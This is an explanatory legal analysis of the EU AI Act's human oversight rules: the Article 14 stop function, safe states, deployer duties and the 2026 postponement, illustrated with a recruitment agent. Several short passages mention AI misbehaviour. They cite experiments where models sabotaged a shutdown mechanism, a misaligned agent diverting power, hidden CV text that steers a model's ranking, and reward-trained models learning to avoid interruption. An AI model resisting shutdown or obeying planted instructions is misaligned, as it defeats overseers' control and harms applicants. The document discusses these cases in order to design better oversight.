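# Stop-button and human oversight duties of providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

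## Who the Act binds, and when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The Act grades AI systems by risk. It bans a handful of practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, and leaves most with few or no obligations. Systems it classifies as high-risk face the strictest requirements short of a ban, including human oversight under Article 14. Paragraph 4(e), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

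The provider, which develops and sells the system, must design it so that someone can stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to supply the people who watch it and would press the stop button. Neither duty applies yet. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for the other.

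### Providers, deployers, systems and models

An employer might use an AI agent to rank job applicants, write to them and book interviews. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools. In this example, a software vendor sells the agent under its own name and wrote its orchestration software, the program that stores the task, calls the model, runs the tools and determines the next step. Another company owns the model, and third parties supply the email and calendar tools.

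Article 3 defines the Act's terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives its full text. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment, but it need not.

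A *provider* is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. If the vendor in the example had hired contractors to build the agent, it would still be the provider because the agent carries its name. "Putting into service" also covers supply for one's own use, so an employer that built its own recruitment agent would be both provider and deployer, and would owe both sets of duties.

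A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The employer is a deployer, but an applicant who uses a chatbot to polish a cover letter is not, because that use is personal.

Article 2 binds providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based, so a vendor in California with customers in Lyon is bound like any other provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the July changes marked.

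The fourth definition covers the model inside the agent. A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality, performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The Act regulates these models in a separate chapter, so the company that made the model in the example is also a "provider", but of a model, and has different duties. Article 14 applies to systems. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface and the Act treats an interface as a system component. The duty to make stopping possible therefore falls on the vendor, for the agent as a whole, even though the vendor did not make the model and does not run the calendar.

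### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system becomes high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its purpose (European Commission, *Article 6*).

The product route applies to AI systems linked to products covered by Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on lifts, toys, medical devices and other goods. A system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must have to pass a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls when a lift's doors close and detects obstacles in the doorway. Even if its provider only wanted to make the lift efficient, the system is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. The 2026 amendment tightened this test by excluding systems used solely for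 convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety. However, a new paragraph 1b still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, such as the one controlling the lift doors.

The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment, which covers recruitment. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The Commission's hiring examples, on its *Employment* page, include a tool that compares CVs with a job description and returns a score or a list of the top five candidates. That tool is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. The Act requires human oversight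 of high-risk systems, and keeping a human in the process does not take a system out of that class.

Annex III has exceptions. A system for a listed use escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
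- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

The exceptions never cover a system that profiles people. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt on the Commission's reading, and so is software that only sends emails acknowledging applications. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. The agent in the example also schedules and sends emails, but it ranks applicants, and the ranking makes it high-risk. (How the Act classifies agents that combine several functions is a harder matter when different companies supply the parts.)

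Most agents are not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to them. The Commission's answer on agents confirms that the Act has no separate category for them, so an agent is high-risk only if it qualifies by one of the two routes. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications, including customer service chatbots, under minimal rules or none. Neither authority gives a figure for agents, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same holds for them, since writing code, answering customers and booking travel are not on the Annex III list. A coding agent with permission to delete a company's database therefore normally needs no stop function under Article 14, while a CV ranker that can only print a list needs one. The Act ties the extent of oversight to a system's autonomy only if the system is high-risk.

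The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, which lists the codes that assessment bodies use to declare what kinds of technology they are competent to assess. The annex creates no duties for anyone who sells or uses an agent.

### Checks before and after sale

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems on the pattern of European product-safety law. It sets requirements that include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements, and uses the CE marking to show that it has passed. After the sale, the provider keeps collecting information about the system in use, and the deployer oversees its operation. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks AI systems on the market, can order a system corrected,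 withdrawn or recalled.

Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the route. The outside body that already examines lifts must also check the lift against the AI requirements. For Annex III systems, recital 43 of the amending regulation confirms that outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The recruitment vendor therefore assesses its own agent, including the stop function, and no outsider has to test the button before the first employer starts using the agent. This makes the later stages and the precision of the requirements much more important.

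Harmonised standards were supposed to make the requirements precise. A provider that follows one of these European technical standards is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still under development.

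### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The two main reasons for the delay are the missing standards and member states' lateness in setting up their national authorities. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026, and by twelve months for Annex I systems, from 2 August 2027. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the signed text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

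| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy (Article 4), the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General start date, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
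| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the Act does not require anyone to build a stop function into a recruitment agent or to assign a person to use it. Some other duties do apply to the companies in the example. Since August, the transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since early 2025, but the amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. An employer can therefore comply even if none of its staff know how to halt the agent.

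The amending regulation did not change the wording of the two central articles, 14 and 26. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 shows no amendments. Only the start date changed for both articles, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page notes.

Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, did change. When someone else turns a system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider, the original provider must now hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk. Directly relevant to the recruitment agent is a change to paragraph 4, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system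 and its suppliers and now names suppliers of AI models alongside those of tools, services and components. These provisions apply from the same 2027 and 2028 dates.

Two further changes affect only the product route. First, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, where the red emergency-stop button is most familiar. The amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, as well as four other articles. Article 26 is not one of those four, so the new requirements will not give a factory that runs an AI-controlled machine any counterpart of the deployer's duties. Second, for the products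 left in Section A, including lifts, a new Article 2(13) empowers the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, wherever the product's own law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the broad reading in Recital 39 of the amendment, once a single unit has lawfully gone on sale, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The rule covers "operators", which include deployers. If the vendor sells its recruitment agent to one customer in November 2027 and never redesigns it, it could still sell the agent in 2029 without an Article 14 stop function, and a private employer that bought it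 then would have no Article 26 duties for it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. In practice, agent software seldom goes two years without changes, and a vendor that rebuilt its product around a new model in 2028 would struggle to argue that the design was unchanged.

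## What a halt in a safe state means

Under Article 14(4), the people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must be able to do five things: understand and monitor the system, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output, reject that output, and stop the system. Point (e) covers stopping. It provides for a stop button "or a similar procedure" and, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also for the overseer to "intervene in the operation" of the system. A stop must bring the system to a "halt" in a "safe state", but the Act defines neither term.

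### The wording of the stop clause

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" introduce the list and qualify all five abilities. They match paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The more natural reading is that proportionality governs how elaborate the stop must be, though a provider could argue that it sometimes removes the need for one. The tool that lists the top five CVs, for example, does nothing between requests, so there is hardly anything to interrupt. A switch that lets an administrator disable it would probably be enough. The recruitment agent needs much more, because it works through hundreds of applications and sends emails on its own.

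To "intervene" in a system's operation is to change what it does while it keeps running, for example by withdrawing its access to the email account or taking one task away from it. To "interrupt" it is to stop it. Although "or" joins the two verbs, the overseer should have both options and choose between them, because the "or" comes in a list of what overseers must be able to do. Similarly, a shop whose customers must be able to pay by card or in cash has to accept both. A provider might still claim that an agent with adjustable settings and no stop function complies. The Commission's short summary of the article, which has no legal force, gives this claim a little support because it mentions monitoring, interpreting and overriding but not stopping.

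A "similar procedure" can be a typed command, a menu item or a short series of steps. The Act does not specify how it must resemble a button, but it is hard to call a helpdesk request that the vendor answers the next working day similar to pressing one. The Act also sets no time limit and does not require the control to be visible or to work in one action. Machine makers have stricter rules. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) cites ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, under which a single human action must trigger the stop and the stop must override all other functions.

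What has to halt is "the system". For the recruitment agent, that means the whole product the vendor sells. It is not enough for the model to stop producing text while the orchestration software goes on sending the emails in its queue. (How to halt an agent made of several companies' parts, and what its safe state would be, needs a step-by-step treatment of its own.)

### Stopping a system and rejecting an output

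Point (d) separately lets the overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter who moves the agent's fortieth-ranked applicant onto the shortlist is using point (d). The agent keeps ranking applicants by the same method. If the recruiter then notices that the agent has marked down everyone with a career break, correcting applicants one at a time will not fix the problem, and the recruiter needs point (e).

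Rejecting outputs works only if a person sees each one in time and can tell that it is wrong. Two scenarios Perez uses to test the law show how this can fail. In one, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. In the other, an ordinary assistant with weak supervision drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. Each of the assistant's outputs looks fine on its own, so only the whole sequence gives the overseer a reason to stop it.

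Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. A halt ends the selling, but the completed trades stand, and unwinding them is slow, costly and incomplete. Likewise, halting the recruitment agent does not withdraw a rejection it has already emailed. For that, the employer needs the power to reverse an output under point (d), so a stop that also locked recruiters out of the agent's records would defeat part of the same article.

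### How "safe state" entered the text

The Commission's original 2021 proposal included a stop button but did not require the system to halt in a safe state. Its clause ended at "a similar procedure" in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. The European Parliament's Amendment 319, adopted on 14 June 2023, added the safe-state requirement, with an exception for cases where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final Act kept the requirement but dropped the exception.

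| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier on the overseer's abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| How a stop must end | Not stated | Halt in a safe state | Halt in a safe state |
| Exception to the stop clause | None | If interference raises risks or harms performance | None |
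| What oversight protects | Health, safety, fundamental rights | The same, plus the environment | Health, safety, fundamental rights |

The part of the exception about performance would have let a provider justify leaving the stop function out of almost any system, since a halted system performs nothing. The part about risk addressed a real problem, because some systems are more dangerous stopped than running.

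The institutions negotiated the final wording behind closed doors, so the reason for dropping both parts can only be inferred. One explanation is that the safe-state requirement already covers the risk. If cutting a system off abruptly would be dangerous, doing so does not bring it to a halt in a safe state, and the provider has to design a gentler stop. Under Parliament's version, the provider could have cited that danger as a reason for having no stop at all. A provider might still argue that the word "proportionate" brings the exception back, but the negotiators' decision to leave out an express exception counts against that argument.

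### What machinery law offers

"Safe state" is a familiar term in machine safety. Under the European Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive, if a machine can keep running despite a fault in its control system, there must be a way to detect the fault so that the machine can reach or keep a safe state. The directive's successor, the Machinery Regulation, has detailed rules on how machines must stop. These rules are a good guide to what a safe stop involves, although they do not bind the maker of a recruitment agent and a court would not have to follow them in interpreting the AI Act.

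Under the Regulation (EUR-Lex version of 29 May 2026), every machine needs a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop. It must be easy to see, quick to reach, and work in every operating mode, and it must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may use the emergency stop only as a back-up to guards and other safeguards.

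The Regulation has an exception similar to the one Parliament wanted for AI. A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. The Commission's guide gives the example of a machine that would become unstable or break up if it stopped faster than normal. The exception covers only the emergency device, so the machine must still have its normal stop. The guide adds that people unfamiliar with the machine must be able to find and reach that stop quickly.

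The technical standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the European edition:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators (the parts that drive movement) immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
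- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Whether it is safe to cut the power depends on the machine. According to the Commission's guide, an immediate cut-off is enough for some machines, but others have components that need power even after the stop, for instance to prevent parts from falling. Cooling systems and dust extractors may also have to keep running throughout. If the power stays on, a fault could restart the machine, so the Regulation requires monitoring of the stopped condition for as long as it lasts.

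Three further rules carry over to software fairly easily. Once part of a machine has stopped, it must not drift from its stopping position in a way that presents a risk. If several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. A power or network failure must not prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the command. An agent that ignored a stop command because its connection dropped a second later would break the equivalent rule for software.

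These rules together imply a working definition of a safe state, although no single provision contains it. A machine is in a safe state when the hazardous process has ended, ending it has created no new hazard, and the machine will stay that way until someone deliberately restarts it.

### Four kinds of interruption

Machinery law mostly deals with equipment in one place. Perez takes a wider view and distinguishes four kinds of interruption, each with a typical example: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI.

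An escalator is the simple case because anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is generally safe, although a sudden halt can throw riders off balance. Even so, people can fail to press the button. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and died ten days later. While he was trapped, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button.

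In a process plant, such as a refinery, stopping is hazardous. The plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, and cutting the power without accounting for this can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, an automatic system drives it to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold or, in a common design, when power or signal is lost. Engineers work out this safe state in advance, whereas the AI Act leaves open what a safe state is.

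On a railway, halting one train changes what is safe for the trains behind and around it. Where the train stops also matters, because a train full of smoke is not in a safe state when halted in a tunnel. On current British carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop and may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off. The design also depends on telling passengers what is happening. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

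Agentic AI combines these difficulties. Its activity runs across models, tools, cloud services and the companies that use them, so a halt at one point may leave the rest running, and no single company can stop all of it. The system may also interfere with the stop. Perez cites experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but concedes that these show only that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

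The four kinds are not a strict ranking, and one system can combine several of them. Perez criticises the Act for not specifying what counts as a safe state. The Act does leave this open, but a single definition covering a lift door, a refinery and a recruitment agent would have been either too vague to be useful or wrong for most of them. The more serious omission is that Article 14 does not expressly require each provider to define the safe state of its own system.

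### A heating network in January

Annex III also covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of heating and electricity. Suppose an AI system of this kind controls the central boiler, pumps and valves that supply hot water to several thousand homes in a town. On a freezing night, the overseer sees the system making erratic changes and presses stop.

If the button triggers a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power to everything the AI controls, the pumps stop. A boiler that burns wood chips keeps producing heat from the fuel already on the grate, and with no water flowing through it, the water inside can boil and the pressure can rise. A Category 1 stop is better because it shuts off the fuel, keeps the pumps running until the boiler has cooled, and then cuts the power. The plant is then safe by the standards of machinery law, but several thousand homes have no heating on a freezing night.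 That is a risk to health, and Article 14(2) makes protecting health one of the aims of oversight.

Article 14(4)(e) requires a way to halt the AI system, not the heating it controls, so the heating can stay on. A sensible design would hand the boiler and pumps to a conventional controller with fixed rules, or to an operator at a control desk, and then stop the AI. This is closest to Category 2, because the power stays on. Stopping the AI and leaving every valve where it was would not be enough, because demand for heat rises towards morning and the settings that suited 2 a.m. will be wrong by 6 a.m.

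The fallback also has to last, as the railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec shows. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. The train had too few hand brakes on to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people. Perez points out that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. The train had been stopped for hours, but its safety depended on an engine that someone else had good reason to switch off. A backup heating controller that ran on the same server as the AI would have a similar weakness.

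Some harm continues even after a stop function has worked. In another of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. They take several days to return to capacity, and people have no other supply in the meantime. The halted agent may be in a safe state, in that it does nothing more, but the country also needed a reserve of water.

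### Whether "safe" covers fundamental rights

The heating network poses physical dangers, while the recruitment agent is unlikely to injure anyone but can discriminate. If "safe" means only physically safe, almost any halt of that agent is safe, and the phrase "in a safe state" adds nothing for much of Annex III, including hiring, education and credit.

The wording of Article 14 supports the narrow meaning. Paragraph 2 lists "health, safety or fundamental rights" as separate items, so the drafters could have mentioned rights again in paragraph 4 if they had wanted a stopped system to respect them as well as safety. The background of the term "safe state" in machine safety also supports this reading.

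The wider meaning is probably the better one, because EU courts generally read a provision in the light of its context and purpose, though no court has yet applied this clause. Paragraph 4 is expressly meant to implement paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, and paragraph 2 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The stop function is therefore one of the means of protecting fundamental rights, and it would be odd if using it could violate them without breaching the article. Reading the clause in context also excludes the environment, because Parliament's attempt to add it to paragraph 2 failed. A halt that released hot water into a river would matter under Article 14 only if it endangered people's health, safety or rights.

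The wider reading has modest consequences for the recruitment agent. Suppose the employer stops it after it has ranked 250 of 400 applicants. If the software treats everyone without a rank as unsuccessful, the halt rejects 150 people whom nobody has assessed. To halt in a safe state, the agent would hold all 400 applications as undecided, mark the ranking as incomplete and pass the files to a recruiter.

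Annex III also covers AI systems that help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits, and here the choice is harder. If an authority halts such a system during a review of claims, payments can either continue or stop until an official has looked at each case. Continuing them risks overpayment, and stopping them may leave a family unable to pay the rent. The wider reading favours continuing, because the authority can usually recover money more easily than a family can recover a lost home. But a provider that builds in this default makes a welfare policy decision that many authorities would expect to make themselves.

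## What the provider must build, document and hand over

Article 14(3) leaves the provider to make many decisions for its customers, such as what happens to benefit payments when its system halts. Before sale, the provider must identify all the oversight measures the system needs, including those the deployer will carry out. The deployer must then carry out its share, because Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the vendor of the recruitment agent writes in those instructions that a recruiter must review each shortlist, every employer that buys the agent is legally required to have that done. Employers keep some freedom in how they organise their staff, but they cannot drop a measure because they find it inconvenient.

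### Finding the hazards

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It must also adopt measures against those risks, test the system against thresholds it set in advance, and revise the analysis when new problems emerge in systems already in use.

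The vendor of the recruitment agent would probably list at least four hazards. The agent may mark down people who took career breaks. It may email a rejection that no recruiter has seen. An applicant may hide text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. Finally, a recruiter in a hurry may approve a shortlist without reading it. If the instructions call for a review, this is foreseeable misuse, which under Article 3(13) includes misuse resulting from predictable human behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft European standard on risk management also requires providers to consider how autonomously a system behaves and how far it adapts in operation.

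Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider has little control over whether an employer's managers will listen to a recruiter who wants to halt the agent. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be acceptable, but the Act does not specify to whom. In practice the provider judges this first, and most of the risk falls on applicants, who have no part in the sale.

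### Dividing the measures

Article 14(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, provides for two types of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the system "when technically feasible", and identifies others that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". It may use "either one or both" types. For the recruitment agent, the vendor might divide the work like this:

| Hazard | What the vendor builds in | What the employer has to do |
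|---|---|---|
| The agent marks down applicants with career breaks | A screen that compares scores across groups, and a stop function | Check the comparison daily and stop the agent if a gap appears |
| The agent emails a rejection that no recruiter has seen | A queue that holds each email until a recruiter approves it | Have a recruiter read the file before approving |
| Hidden text in a CV manipulates the ranking | A filter that flags hidden text | Read flagged CVs by hand |
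| Recruiters approve shortlists unread | A display of the reasons for each rank | Train recruiters and limit how many files each handles in a day |

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from a German engineering association, says Article 14 sets design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. This is accurate but incomplete, because the provider also writes the deployer's operational duties.

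The proportionality test in paragraph 3 is hard to apply when autonomy and context vary between customers. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone, and one product may offer both as settings. If the recruitment agent has an automatic mode, the vendor needs measures for that mode, such as alerts to a recruiter's phone, which would be unnecessary when a recruiter confirms each email. Context is harder to account for because the vendor cannot see it. A firm with thirty applicants for one post and a supermarket chain with thirty thousand need different arrangements, so the vendor has to write for both or restrict the intended purpose to one.

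### How much work the provider can pass on

Taken alone, "either one or both" would allow a provider to build nothing and put all its oversight measures in the manual. Article 9(5) stands in the way. It requires the provider to do three things:

- eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
- where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate;
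- give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has almost the same list, but expressly requires manufacturers to follow it in order of priority. The AI Act leaves out that wording, so a provider could argue that it may rely on whichever item is cheapest. The provider could also argue that Article 14(3), as the more specific rule on oversight, should prevail over Article 9.

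Neither argument is very convincing. The design duty extends as far as is technically feasible, so a provider that skips a feasible design measure has breached it, even if the manual contains a good warning. The two articles do not conflict, because Article 14(3) still applies to measures that only the deployer can carry out. Cost is not expressly an excuse, since "technically feasible" refers to engineering. However, the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) gives a provider some room to reject a very expensive measure against a small risk.

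If the vendor's manual requires recruiters to check every ranking before the agent sends the matching email, but the agent sends it within seconds, the recruiters cannot comply. A queue that holds the emails is simple to program, so the vendor has to build one. Even with the queue, checking 400 applicants at three minutes a file takes twenty hours, and a vendor that advertises its agent as saving recruiters' time can hardly assume that they will take that long. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use.

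Other work belongs to the employer, because software cannot give a recruiter the authority to halt hiring or ensure that a trained person is on duty. Some tasks need both companies. For example, the vendor can build a screen that compares scores across groups, but someone who knows the vacancy has to judge whether a gap has an innocent explanation.

The provider nearly always has to build the stop function, because Article 14(4) requires the system to be supplied in a form that the overseer can stop. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the provider cannot simply instruct the overseer to close the browser, because that would not stop the agent. A provider might rely on an existing control if the software runs on the employer's own machines and an ordinary shutdown command leaves every application in order, but it would have to check this and explain the procedure.

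### Constraints the agent cannot override

Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The provider would build in these constraints. A recital cannot create a duty that is not in the articles, but EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

A constraint on an AI agent is more reliable when software outside the model enforces it than when it appears only in the model's instructions. The vendor could instruct the model never to send a rejection without approval. The model will usually comply, but it may misinterpret the rule, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a CV. The vendor could instead have the orchestration software block every email from reaching the mail tool until a recruiter clicks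 "approve". The model cannot bypass this rule, whatever text it produces, as long as it has no other route to the mail tool and cannot change the software.

Nannini and colleagues list limiting an agent's privileges outside the model as one of the compliance challenges specific to agents. They also identify a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, will produce models that evade oversight. A model that gets more reward when nobody interrupts it could learn to avoid interruption without any developer intending it, which is a good reason to put the stop function outside the model too.

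Constraints also give the overseer more time to intervene. An agent with 400 rejections to send could finish within minutes. If the software caps it at twenty an hour and a recruiter stops it after half an hour, about ten rejections will have gone out.

The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. For the recruitment agent, this could be an alert when the rejection rate for one group suddenly rises. As worded, the recital also calls for the provider's measures to guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. This is less realistic, because a provider cannot guarantee that a customer's head of HR will back a recruiter who halts hiring for a day. The provider can only specify what the role requires and leave the employer to meet those requirements.

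### One file for the authorities, another for the deployer

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a description of the risk management system and an assessment of both the oversight measures the system needs under Article 14 and the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The provider must complete the documentation before sale, keep it up to date and hold it for the authorities for ten years.

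An "assessment" should give reasons as well as a list. The vendor would have to explain why it expects a recruiter to notice a problem in time, and why it left the daily comparison of scores to the employer. An authority could later use this explanation to find out whether the vendor passed on work that it could have eliminated through design. But the deployer has no general right to see the file, and for most Annex III systems no outside body checks it before sale.

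The employer receives the instructions for use, which must set out the oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output (Article 13(3)(d)). The information must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand it (Article 13(2)). A sentence such as "users should ensure appropriate human oversight" fails this test because an employer cannot tell from it what to do.

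The Act has no template for the passage on stopping. A usable passage for the recruitment agent would explain where the control is, who needs access to it, how long a halt takes, and what happens to queued emails and half-ranked applicants. It should also cover who may restart the agent and after what checks. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

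Instructions can also demand too much. A vendor worried about liability has a reason to write "verify every output", which protects the vendor but puts the employer in breach whenever staff are too busy to check everything. An employer would be wise to read the oversight measures before buying, since carrying them out adds to the cost of using the system.

### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

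Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14. The guide came out of a pilot scheme with companies, was revised on 10 December 2025 and is not legally binding. It uses two invented cases throughout: a system that proposes aid payments to families and a smart insulin pump.

AESIA recommends that the provider supply an interface that lets both technical and non-technical staff monitor the system, and notes that such interfaces are usually still at an early stage. In the aid case, the officials who grant payments would see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions are and how consistently the system treats similar families. The provider also supplies guidance on roles, procedures and training, which the deployer adapts to its own organisation. AESIA also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed the training.

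A more unusual recommendation is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. The insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot the error and enter the right dose. The provider builds the mode and the deployer uses it for testing and training. AESIA limits it to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This is an easy and sensible way to deal with over-reliance, and the recruitment vendor could copy it by planting a badly ranked CV in a practice batch.

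AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who validates each action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who can reverse actions afterwards. For high-risk uses it generally favours prior validation, even when there are many actions, because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse. A recruiter, for example, would approve every rejection. Article 14 requires prior validation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

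AESIA lets the deployer choose the autonomy level and has the provider build the mechanisms for each. This is not fully consistent with Article 14(3), which requires the provider to match the oversight measures to the system's autonomy before sale. The two are compatible if the provider offers a fixed set of modes, each with its own measures, and the deployer picks one. If the instructions permit only prior validation, an employer that ran the agent without approvals could not cite AESIA's guide in its defence.

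At every level, AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and mentions a business continuity plan to restore the process that the system supported. It says little else about stopping, and does not explain how immediate deactivation is supposed to end in a safe state, even though a patient may depend on the next insulin dose. AESIA also lists 32 documents that could help to show compliance. It assigns twenty to the provider, eleven to the deployer and one to both. Only one of the 32, a manual from the provider, specifically describes how the deployer can interrupt the system.

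### The draft standard on human oversight

AESIA's guide refers readers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, for the technical detail, but that reference is now out of date. An older catalogue entry at ISS, Serbia's standards institute, shows that Part 1 of the standard once covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March 2026, ISS (2026) registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 covered only logging, as the draft text of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Part 1 is still partly relevant to oversight, because one clause deals with the logging of events that help the deployer monitor the system.

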